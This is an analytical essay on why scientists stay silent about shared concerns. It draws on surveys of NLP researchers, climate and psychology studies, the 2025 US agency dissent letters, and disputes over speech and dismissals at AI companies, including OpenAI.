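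The two errors can occur together, because false consensus is a difference between people who hold different views, and pluralistic ignorance is an error in what the group as a whole believes. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found both in a sample of 6,119 US adults. Polls from the same year, with the same wording, put support for four climate policies at 66 to 80 per cent, but respondents guessed 37 to 43 per cent on average. Republicans, who were less likely to support the policies themselves, gave estimates 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats did, which is consistent with false consensus. But Democrats' estimates were also below half, so both groups mistook a majority view for a minority one.

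Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance can each occur without the other. If citizens all cheer a dictator and all know that the cheering is fake, they are falsifying their preferences but are not mistaken about each other's views. In a university department where nobody ever discusses a subject, everyone may be wrong about what the others think, even though no one has said anything false.

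### How silence feeds the mistake

Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland showed in 1987 how members of a group can misread one another's silence. They gave students an article written to be incomprehensible and told them they could ask for help if they had serious trouble with it. Nobody asked. The students thought embarrassment had kept them from asking, but assumed the others hadn't asked because they understood the article. Scientists at a meeting where nobody objects to a plan can similarly infer that their colleagues support it.

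People can also misjudge their colleagues' views when one side speaks up less than the other. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 70 privately worry about a technology. Half of the other 30 say publicly that they are not worried, but only 7 of the 70 say that they are. A newcomer who judges by these statements concludes that about a third of the field is worried. If that impression persuades 4 of the 7 to stop talking, the next newcomer hears 15 unworried colleagues and 3 worried ones, and concludes that only a sixth are worried, even though no one's private opinion has changed. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* describes a simulation that works similarly, in which each simulated person estimates the whole population's opinion from what eight neighbours express.

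People who think they are in a minority seem to talk less. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) found that people concerned about climate change were less willing to discuss it if they underestimated how many others were concerned. They held back because they expected to seem less competent, not because they feared being disliked. If scientists react the same way, the effect could be strong, since their careers depend so heavily on looking competent.

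### Common knowledge

Telling scientists that their colleagues agree with them doesn't necessarily lead them to sign, because they also need to know what their colleagues have been told. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe work in the same laboratory. Each privately supports an open letter, believes the other two oppose it, and will sign only if they both do. The laboratory holds an anonymous poll and emails each of them the result, which shows that all three support the letter. If Anna doesn't know that Ben and Chloe got the email too, she may think they still expect opposition and won't sign, so she may not sign either.

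Anna now knows that Ben and Chloe agree with her, but not whether Ben has opened his email. If he hasn't, he still thinks he is alone and won't sign. Even if she learns that he has read it, she can't be sure he knows that she and Chloe have, and if he doubts it, he will hold back for the same reason she did. If the head of the laboratory instead reads the result aloud at a meeting, all three hear it and see each other hear it. The result is then common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Anna learns no more about the letter's support at the meeting than she would from the email, but she also learns that Ben and Chloe know the result.

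Common knowledge makes it safe for all three to sign, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. If each expects the others to hold back for some other reason, they can all keep waiting.

A published survey falls between the email and the meeting, because anyone in the field can read it but few people can be sure which of their colleagues have.

### What AI researchers thought their colleagues believed in 2022

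The strongest measurement of this kind among AI researchers comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They took the idea from David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had surveyed philosophers partly to check whether the "received wisdom" in philosophy was what most philosophers thought or only what most of them thought the others thought.

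Respondents marked each of 32 statements as agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They had no neutral option but could reject the question or say they knew too little, and the percentages exclude those answers. Respondents also predicted what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each statement by choosing one of five bands (0–20 per cent, 20–40 per cent and so on). Michael and colleagues scored each prediction as the midpoint of its band, so "0–20" counted as 10, and then averaged the scores.

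| Statement (shortened) | Agreed (%) | Average prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17 | 47 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical challenges | 25 | 47 |
| NLP should draw more on other sciences | 82 | 53 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88 | 65 |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67 | 48 |
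| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73 | 57 |
| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58 | 56 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36 | 37 |

The largest gap was on scaling, meaning the use of more data and computing power with existing methods. On average, respondents predicted that nearly half the field believed scaling would be enough, but only about one in six did. Respondents also underestimated how many colleagues thought most NLP research was dubious. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to say so publicly, which would lead others to underestimate how common their view is.

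Respondents did predict how many of their colleagues would agree with the statement about catastrophe, and their average prediction was almost exactly right. This counts against the idea that NLP researchers in 2022 kept quiet about catastrophic risk because they wrongly believed hardly anyone shared their concern. But the result may depend on the wording. "Plausible" can mean anything from likely to barely possible, and some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than nuclear war.

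Individual researchers' predictions were much less accurate than the average prediction. Across the whole survey, respondents who called themselves "completely confident" in their predictions did worst, missing by an average of 20.9 percentage points. Those who were only "slightly confident" did best, missing by 18.5. On catastrophe, the overestimates and underestimates must have largely cancelled out. Some of the researchers who guessed too low may well have kept quiet as a result, even though the field as a whole was not mistaken.

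The scoring also exaggerates some of the gaps. A respondent who picked a band at random would predict 50 per cent agreement on average, so uncertain guessers pull the average prediction for each statement towards the middle. The results largely fit that pattern. Respondents underestimated agreement with 19 of the 20 statements that a majority agreed with, and got the other one right. They overestimated agreement with seven of the ten that a minority agreed with. The average prediction for scaling, 47 per cent, is close to what random guessing would give.

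But guesswork can't explain all of the errors, because statements with similar support would then have received similar predictions. While 82 per cent of respondents wanted NLP to draw more on other sciences and 87 per cent expected the field to have a good effect on the world in future, the average predictions were 53 and 71 per cent. Respondents also predicted more support for scaling (47 per cent) than for the view that funding and jobs in NLP would collapse within ten years (38 per cent), although the second view had nearly twice as many supporters. Researchers seem to have mistaken the attention that large models were getting for agreement among their colleagues. A pull towards 50 per cent also can't explain the errors about US climate policy, where the true figures were well above half and the guesses were well below it.

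Sampling is a more serious problem. Michael and colleagues set out to study researchers with at least two recent papers at the main NLP venues. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 met that criterion, about 5 per cent of the 6,323 who qualified. Of these 327 respondents, 73 per cent were academics. The United States accounted for 58 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent of members of the field's professional association, and Asia and the Pacific for 8 per cent, compared with 26 per cent of members.

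This affects the gaps between predicted and actual opinions as well as the opinions themselves, because respondents were predicting the views of the whole field and Michael and colleagues could check those predictions only against the few who answered. The predictions about scaling are unlikely to be right, since about 49 per cent of non-respondents would have to hold a view that only 17 per cent of respondents held. The close match on catastrophe is less secure. If only a quarter of non-respondents thought a catastrophe plausible, respondents overestimated the field's concern by more than ten points.

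Michael and colleagues collected these figures before ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and before the 2023 public statements on AI risk. When the paper appeared in 2023, they noted that newer models might have changed people's views. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers can misjudge one another badly, but it doesn't show what they believe about their colleagues today.

### Do climate scientists misjudge one another?

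*Climate of silence* also mentions that researchers have found pluralistic ignorance among climate scientists, who "underestimate concern among other scientific experts". It cites *Seepage* (Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, 2015), which makes a weaker claim. *Seepage* argues that years of public attacks on climate science may have led scientists to take positions they would otherwise have been less likely to take, and it lists pluralistic ignorance as one of three psychological mechanisms that could produce this effect. Its evidence is a case study of how scientists interpreted 15 years of temperature records. The case study concerns what scientists wrote about the climate, and they could have written the same things without misjudging how concerned their colleagues were.

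*Seepage* therefore gives a reason to suspect that climate scientists misjudge one another, but it doesn't measure whether they do. Some climate scientists found the argument convincing. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University said it struck a chord with him, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*. Richard Betts of the UK Met Office, however, published a long critique of the paper.

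A proper test would ask climate scientists how concerned they are and how concerned they think their colleagues are, as the NLP survey did. It would also need a reliable measure of colleagues' actual concern, which is hard to get. Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, asked German politicians what share of the public would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change. The 1,599 replies, some of which may have come from staff, were 29 points too low compared with one representative sample of Germans and 56 points too low compared with another. The politicians underestimated public support on either measure, but the choice of sample changes the size of the error by 27 points, nearly half of the larger gap.

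### Does correcting the mistake change what people do?

If people stay quiet because they misjudge their colleagues' views, telling them what their colleagues think should help. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, which Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott published in 2020. They brought together 500 young married men in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that 63 per cent of the others in the room would agree.

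The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for women. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Three to five months later, the researchers asked whether the wives had applied for a job outside the home. In the informed group, 16 per cent had, compared with 6 per cent in the other group. The number who had such jobs rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance.

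Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing pluralistic ignorance*, had earlier tried correcting students' misjudgements of one another's attitudes to alcohol. They randomly assigned new students to a group discussion of either these misjudgements or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed the misjudgements reported drinking less than the others.

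Correcting misperceptions has had much less effect in recent climate research. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) studied 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who accepted human-caused climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Giving participants the correct figure had almost no effect on their willingness to change their lifestyle or on their support for government action. The estimated increase in their willingness to express their opinion was very small, and the true effect could have been zero.

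Tiede, Maur and Betsch (2026) tested actual behaviour in *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, which covers five experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States. In one experiment, 37 per cent of participants said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to an environmental charity, but only 4 per cent did when they had the chance (reported in Milligan, 2026, *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*). Participants slightly underestimated how many others would say yes (34 per cent) and greatly overestimated how many would donate (23 per cent). In later experiments, people who learned that 68 per cent of others were willing to contribute said they were more willing themselves, but they did not donate more.

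Much of the difference probably comes from what was stopping people. Most of the Saudi men already approved of women working, but they lived among the neighbours whose disapproval they feared, and those neighbours would see that a wife had a job. The correction removed the main obstacle, and signing up meant giving up only a gift card. Someone deciding whether to donate 1 per cent of their income has little reason to fear disapproval, since nobody needs to know, but they do have to give up the money. Learning that strangers across the country support climate action doesn't reduce that amount. Tiede, quoted by the University of Erfurt, also thinks practical obstacles matter more than misperception.

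The size of the original mistake explains less. The Saudi men underestimated support by 24 points, not much more than the Brazilians in the 11-country study did, yet the correction did not spur the Brazilians to act. The design of the experiments may matter too. Mauro Bertolotti, a psychologist who was not involved in Tiede's work, told Milligan that such simplified tasks might not reflect how people decide on donations in real life.

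Signing a public statement resembles the Saudi case in that it is visible, it costs no money, and the people likely to judge the signer are colleagues. Correcting misperceptions of others' views also seems to affect speech more readily than other behaviour. In *Climate of silence*, concerned participants became more willing to discuss climate change once they learned that others shared their concern. In *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, two of three messages about what other people think or do about climate change made participants more willing to share climate information on social media, but none of the three increased the number of trees they earned for a planting scheme, and one reduced it.

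Signing a statement is harder in one respect than the choice the Saudi men faced. A man in Riyadh needed only his neighbours' tolerance, so learning privately what they thought was enough. A scientist who doesn't want to be one of only five signatories needs others to sign too, and so needs to know that they have seen the same survey results. Announcing the results to the whole field at once would therefore probably work better than sending them to each scientist privately.

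Correcting people's estimates of how many others share their view can also discourage them from speaking out, since it encourages only those who had guessed too low. Geiger and colleagues restricted their main tests to people who accepted climate change, because sceptics who learned they were in the minority might become less willing to talk. In 2022, NLP researchers who thought an AI catastrophe plausible were also in a minority, and the average prediction of that minority's size was almost correct. If researchers who had judged their colleagues' views correctly were still reluctant to speak, the reluctance must have had another cause, such as the consequences they expected.

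## What scientists risk by speaking

A scientist who agrees with a public statement, and knows that many colleagues do too, may still expect to be punished for signing it. Colleagues can stop inviting them to conferences, an employer can dismiss them, a government can investigate them, and strangers can send threats. Fear of these consequences can stop scientists from signing even where they almost never occur.

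Researchers can measure the harm only to scientists who did speak. Someone who is sure they would lose their job keeps quiet, and nobody learns whether they were right. The recorded harm may therefore be less than what scientists who stayed quiet would have suffered. Surveys can also overstate the harm, because people who have had a bad experience are probably more willing to answer questions about it.

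### Colleagues

The most detailed evidence on fear of colleagues comes from psychology. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues interviewed 41 scholars about which research conclusions were taboo, then settled on ten. These were mostly about sex, race or political bias, and one was that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. In late 2021 the researchers invited 4,603 professors at 133 US universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least part of it. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each conclusion was true, and how reluctant they would be to share their view in a professional setting.

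The professors' average reluctance to speak ranged from 26 to 50 across the ten conclusions. For nine of them, professors who thought the conclusion was true were more reluctant than those who thought it was false. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, which doubters were more reluctant to discuss. Anyone judging the field by its conference discussions would therefore tend to underestimate how many psychologists hold the less acceptable view.

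Survey respondents also rated, from 0 to 100, how much risk they would run by sharing their views openly. Later they rated, also from 0 to 100, how far they would support various actions against a scholar who offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation for race or gender differences in outcomes such as career success.

| Consequence | Average risk respondents saw for themselves | Average support for doing it to a peer |
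|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64 | 11 |
| Ostracism | 55 | 15 |
| Pejorative labels | 53 | 10 |
| Career damage (feared); refusal to hire or promote (supported) | 45 | 15 |
| Harm to students and colleagues by association | 41 | 5 |
| Dismissal | 18 | 6 |

The professors feared much more punishment than they said they would support. The two columns measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, and attacks on social media can come from students or strangers. But the second column concerns the most taboo conclusions, and support for punishing someone over a milder conclusion would presumably be lower.

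Clark and colleagues offer two explanations. The professors may overestimate how many of their peers favour punishment, which would be pluralistic ignorance again, or they may be reacting sensibly to the few who do. A small minority can do a lot of damage in a profession that relies on peer review. Suppose one reviewer in ten would mark down a grant application because the applicant had signed a statement. An application sent to five randomly chosen reviewers would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of reaching at least one such reviewer. If one bad score is enough to get it rejected, the applicant has good reason to worry even though nine in ten reviewers are tolerant.

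Tenured and untenured professors scored almost the same on an overall index of self-censorship, at 40.0 and 40.6. The two groups were also about equally worried about dismissal, which tenure is meant to prevent. Tenure doesn't guarantee other professional benefits, such as conference invitations. These findings weaken the idea that scientists in secure posts sign more freely, which was one possible reading of the rival letters among mathematicians.

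Signing can itself offend colleagues. On a scale from maximum contempt (0) to maximum admiration (100), respondents gave an average of 26 to peers who campaign or petition to have papers retracted on moral grounds, and 71 to peers who campaign against fraudulent data. A psychologist who privately agrees with a moral petition against a paper may decline to sign because most of the department would think less of the signers. Many climate scientists similarly worry that advocacy of any kind damages their credibility.

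What colleagues actually do to one another is harder to count. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence and argued that scientists do much of the suppressing of scientific ideas themselves, often with good intentions. They may want to protect a vulnerable group from a finding, or a junior colleague from the reaction to it. When a mentor protects a student by advising them to drop a risky topic, Clark and colleagues call it benevolent censorship.

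The review cites a national survey of US faculty in which 34 per cent said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. Between 4 and 11 per cent said they had been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, for their teaching or research. Ninety-one per cent said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media. Much of that must be ordinary tact, so a better guide to how much the literature loses is the 25 per cent who said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications.

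The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech group, counted 486 cases between 2000 and June 2023 in which people targeted scholars for their teaching or research. That is about 21 a year among more than a million college teachers, though the yearly number has risen. FIRE can count only cases that become public, so it would miss a reviewer who invents a technical objection to a paper they find distasteful, perhaps without realizing it. Stephen Ceci and colleagues found something similar when they sent ethics boards research proposals that were identical except for the group whose treatment the study would examine. The boards more often rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men, and gave reasons, such as small samples, that they didn't apply consistently.

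Several of the review's 39 authors have said publicly that they think academia is too censorious, and some work for FIRE, so they are not neutral. The psychology survey had a response rate of about 10 per cent, and 93 per cent of respondents placed themselves at or to the left of the political midpoint. The taboos it covered are also specific to US universities, and a warning about a new technology doesn't offend in the same way. Still, the survey shows that people can be very afraid even when most of their colleagues say they would leave them alone.

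### Strangers

In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had commented on COVID-19 in the media or on social media, most of them in the United States, Britain and Germany. According to Times Higher Education's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* (2021), seven in ten reported negative consequences. More than 40 per cent had suffered emotional or psychological distress, 22 per cent had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15 per cent had received death threats.

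These measured harms are serious, but they don't show how likely a typical scientist is to suffer them. *Nature* found its respondents largely through the lists of experts that science media centres keep for journalists, which favour people who often appear in the media. In 2022, the news staff of *Science* surveyed a broader group of researchers who had published on COVID-19, whether or not they had talked about it in public. Of the 510 who replied, 38 per cent reported harassment, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Even COVID researchers were not insulated from harassment and death threats* (2022). The two surveys asked different questions, but we would expect the lower figure if publicity attracts abuse.

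In a US survey from the same year, 228 of 359 physicians, scientists and trainees (64 per cent) reported being harassed over their comments on the pandemic, according to *Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse*. But the survey, *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, recruited through Twitter and set out to study people who had experienced harassment, so the 64 per cent can't be read as a rate for the profession.

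The Hospitalist reported that some of *Nature*'s respondents said abuse had made them less willing to talk to the media. In *Public backlash against science communicators*, an interview study, every participant knew or suspected that some scientists had censored themselves after public attacks. Some of those scientists had dropped a research topic, while others had only turned down certain interviews or left a social media platform. Several later came back, so the retreat may be temporary. Participants also noticed that the scientists who stay visible are the ones who can tolerate sustained hostility.

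Scientists who rejected the official line on COVID-19 describe more serious consequences. Those interviewed for *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* reported dismissals, official inquiries, lost medical licences and retracted papers. It is easy to verify that someone lost a licence, but harder to verify why. Clark and colleagues point out in a 2023 review that someone whose work deserved rejection may sincerely believe it was censored, and that no one can observe how the same work would have fared with the opposite conclusion.

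Signing a letter usually attracts less attention than giving an interview. One signer among a thousand is unlikely to be singled out, unless they are famous or are the person journalists call for a quote. The risk of harassment therefore better explains why scientists decline to lead a campaign than why they decline to join a long list.

### Governments and the US dissent letters of 2025

A government can harm scientists in ways that colleagues and strangers cannot. The US Senate, for example, investigated the chemist Linus Pauling over his petition against nuclear tests. Foreign researchers are especially exposed. In March 2025 the US government revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, and detained her for more than six weeks. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. The article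 was not about science, but her detention could make any researcher on a US visa wary of signing a public statement.

The National Academies letter gave lost funding as a reason for scientists' silence. Lost funding is harder to document, because an agency can nearly always give a scientific reason for turning down an application.

Five protests by federal employees in the summer of 2025 make it easier to compare what staff feared with what happened to them. In each, staff of a US agency criticised the Trump administration's cuts or its treatment of their work, and could sign by name or anonymously. The Bethesda Declaration by NIH staff came first. Three weeks later, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "Declaration of Dissent", which had more than 170 named signers and about 100 unnamed, according to the Associated Press. Staff at the space agency NASA, the National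 Science Foundation (NSF) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) followed.

| Agency and month | Named at launch | Unnamed at launch | What happened to named signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, June | 92 | 250 | One on paid leave for about six months, then reinstated |
| EPA, June | about 170 | about 100 | About 140 investigated; 15 to 20 dismissed, most others suspended |
| NASA, July | about half of nearly 300 | about half | No discipline |
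| NSF, July | 1 | 148 | No discipline |
| FEMA, August | about 35 | about 140 | More than a dozen on paid leave for eight months, then reinstated |

The information about outcomes outside the EPA comes from *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026), by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group that represents some of the dismissed EPA staff. PEER has an interest in making the EPA look exceptional, but the other agencies could easily contradict it if it were wrong.

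On 3 July 2025, three days after the declaration appeared, the EPA told about 140 signers that they were under investigation and put them on leave. It began dismissing some of them at the end of August. The agency said in a statement quoted by Newsday that the declaration contained "inaccurate information designed to mislead the public" and that supervisors had decided each case individually. In early September the agency suspended about 100 others for two weeks without pay, according to their union (Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025)). Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) put the number dismissed at around 15, and a letter from 22 senators, published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), put it at 20, so between 11 and 14 per cent of the signers under investigation lost their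 jobs.

*Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no 'concern'* (Bogardus, 2026) reports, from released emails, that the agency's own ethics staff had concluded that summer that the signers were within their rights. The senators' letter adds that an EPA personnel lawyer warned managers that discipline would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that the agency then relied on a charge of "conduct unbecoming" a federal employee. The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, has defended the investigation before Congress.

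The dismissed signers were within their rights but have not yet got their jobs back. Six of them appealed in late 2025 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, and the case was still pending in May 2026. Wagner (2026), in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, reported in July that seven former employees had sued. They say the agency singled them out because they had fewer civil service protections, not because of any wrongdoing. The union also sued in September, accusing the EPA's leaders of ending its contract partly to make it easier to discipline signers, according to Wagner (2026), in *EPA union sues management over contract termination*.

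The 250 unnamed NIH signers feared worse consequences than their named colleagues ended up facing. But in June 2025 nobody could have known that NIH would leave its signers almost entirely alone and that the EPA would not, though both groups did much the same thing. PEER's director has complained about this inconsistency. A cautious NIH employee deciding whether to sign would have had to allow for the kind of treatment the EPA signers later received.

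In the table, 27 per cent of the NIH signers gave their names, before any agency had punished anyone, and about 63 per cent of the EPA signers did. After the EPA put its signers on leave, the named share was about half at NASA, less than 1 per cent at the NSF and about a fifth at FEMA. Agencies evidently differ for other reasons, such as how the organisers collected signatures, and five letters are too few to separate those reasons from any chilling effect of the EPA's action.

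### AI companies

The First Amendment restrains governments, so staff of a private company can't rely on it against their employer. They may also have more money at stake than civil servants, because AI companies pay researchers partly in equity, which can be worth much more than their salary.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, refused to sign. He believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

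After the report, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company told former employees that it would not do so, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity. If Altman was right, nobody had lost vested equity for speaking, but the threat would still have silenced anyone who signed to protect their savings. The threat also stayed hidden, because people who can't mention an agreement can't explain why they are quiet.

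In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The group is too small to be more than an illustration, but whether signers gave their names closely matched whether they had left their companies.

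The letter's signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Legislators have since added some protections. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must arise from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. From August 2026, European Union whistleblower protection also covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. A bipartisan bill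 introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would create similar protection nationally.

These laws give little protection to someone who signs a public statement. California's covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An open letter is public and usually expresses an opinion about an industry rather than reporting a particular danger at one firm. A much older California law might protect signers better. It forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and petitioning the government is plainly political, but a signer would have to sue a former employer to rely on it.

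AI researchers seem to distinguish between quieter and louder forms of protest. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 who had papers at two leading conferences, 17 per cent of those they contacted. They asked respondents who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Most of these opponents said they would avoid the project, raise it with a superior or sign a petition against it. Of all respondents, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in the media or online. A threat to resign can stay within the organisation, which may explain why more people chose that option than speaking out. These are predictions about a hypothetical case, made when machine-learning researchers could easily find other jobs,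 and people usually act less boldly than they say they would in a questionnaire.

#### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. The dispute is about confidential information and contact with outsiders. The company did not dismiss them for signing a petition, and neither side has suggested that it did. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

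OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company's phrase is "breach of trust". The three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported. Their individual accounts are more specific:

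- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that was auditing the company's response to a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He says that OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the company told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
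- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to human inspection. The letter says that Balesni consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence, which a company may have legal reasons not to publish. Both explanations could also be partly true, since an employer can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

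The letter's broader claim is that the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees respond to what they think happened. Such fear is more likely when the grounds are unclear. If the company had named the rule and the breach, staff who had followed the rule could relax. Without that information, the safe course is to avoid anything the three were known for. A charge as vague as "conduct unbecoming" could have the same effect at the EPA.

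The evidence for the claim is still thin. It consists mainly of what three people with a grievance say about colleagues they don't name. They also describe a fear of raising concerns at work and dealing with outside auditors, which differs from a fear of signing a petition that hundreds of colleagues have signed. Wang's public warning mentioned both activities: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The next large statement by AI employees will provide a rough test. If the share of signers who withhold their names rises more at OpenAI than at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, Korbak and colleagues were probably right about the effect, though this wouldn't show whether they were right about the cause.

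### When doubt is the costly view

Speaking openly can also hurt people who think AI risk is exaggerated, if they work among people who take it seriously. Many AI safety organisations depend on a few funders who regard the risk as grave, and colleagues there often share friends and housing. An employee who came to doubt the danger would also be questioning the reason for their own job.

In 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a critique of the academic field that studies human extinction. Cremer wrote afterwards that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it, and that some colleagues feared funders would turn against the pair and their institutions. They criticised the field's methods and politics without denying that AI is dangerous, though a denial would probably have been no more welcome. However,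 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, offered $225,000 in prizes in 2023 for essays that might change its views on AI, including essays arguing that the risk was lower than it thought. Few fields pay their critics at all, though prize money does less to protect a winner's friendships than their finances.

The evidence on this side is anecdotal, and nobody has surveyed AI safety researchers as Clark and colleagues surveyed psychologists. The psychologists who were reluctant to speak were those who disagreed with the prevailing view, whatever it was, and such a survey might find the same.

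This kind of pressure can also lead people to sign. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just fired. Business Insider later reported that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Once nine in ten employees had signed, the rest would have been easy to identify.

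## Professional caution, tested on climate science

A scientist with nothing to fear from signing a public statement may still think that signing isn't a scientist's job. Many scientists learn to claim no more than their data support, to treat startling results with extra suspicion, and to leave policy to politicians. Someone who follows these rules can keep quiet even about a danger they believe in.

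Suppose a glaciologist declines to sign a letter warning that seas will probably rise by more than a metre this century. If she agrees but worries that a reviewer will mark down her next grant application, she is censoring herself under threat. If she can't tell whether the rise will be 40 centimetres or two metres, she is uncertain and has no hidden view. She is being professionally cautious if she thinks such a rise likely but believes that scientists shouldn't publish a figure without a reliable model behind it, or shouldn't lobby governments.

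If only fear stops a scientist from signing by name, she might sign anonymously. If she is uncertain, she would give the same answer in private as in public. If she is cautious, she might give her estimate in an anonymous survey but still refuse to sign a statement anonymously, because she objects to signing itself. Motives are often mixed, since colleagues who believe in caution may punish people who abandon it.

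### Hansen and the missing glaciologists

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen describes testifying in a lawsuit between carmakers and California's air regulator. He had said that seas would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked him which glaciologists publicly agreed: "Name one!" Hansen couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in conversations and emails with relevant scientists. He called what held them back "scientific reticence".

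Hansen traces part of this reticence to scientific method, which rewards scepticism, and to journals, which more readily accept papers full of caveats. He also describes a "John Mercer effect", named after the glaciologist who warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise seas by several metres. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist gained more authority, and he believed that those who played down the danger did better at winning funds. The US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund Hansen's own research after he published a paper on warming in 1981. His term "reticence" therefore covers fear of such treatment as well as scientific caution.

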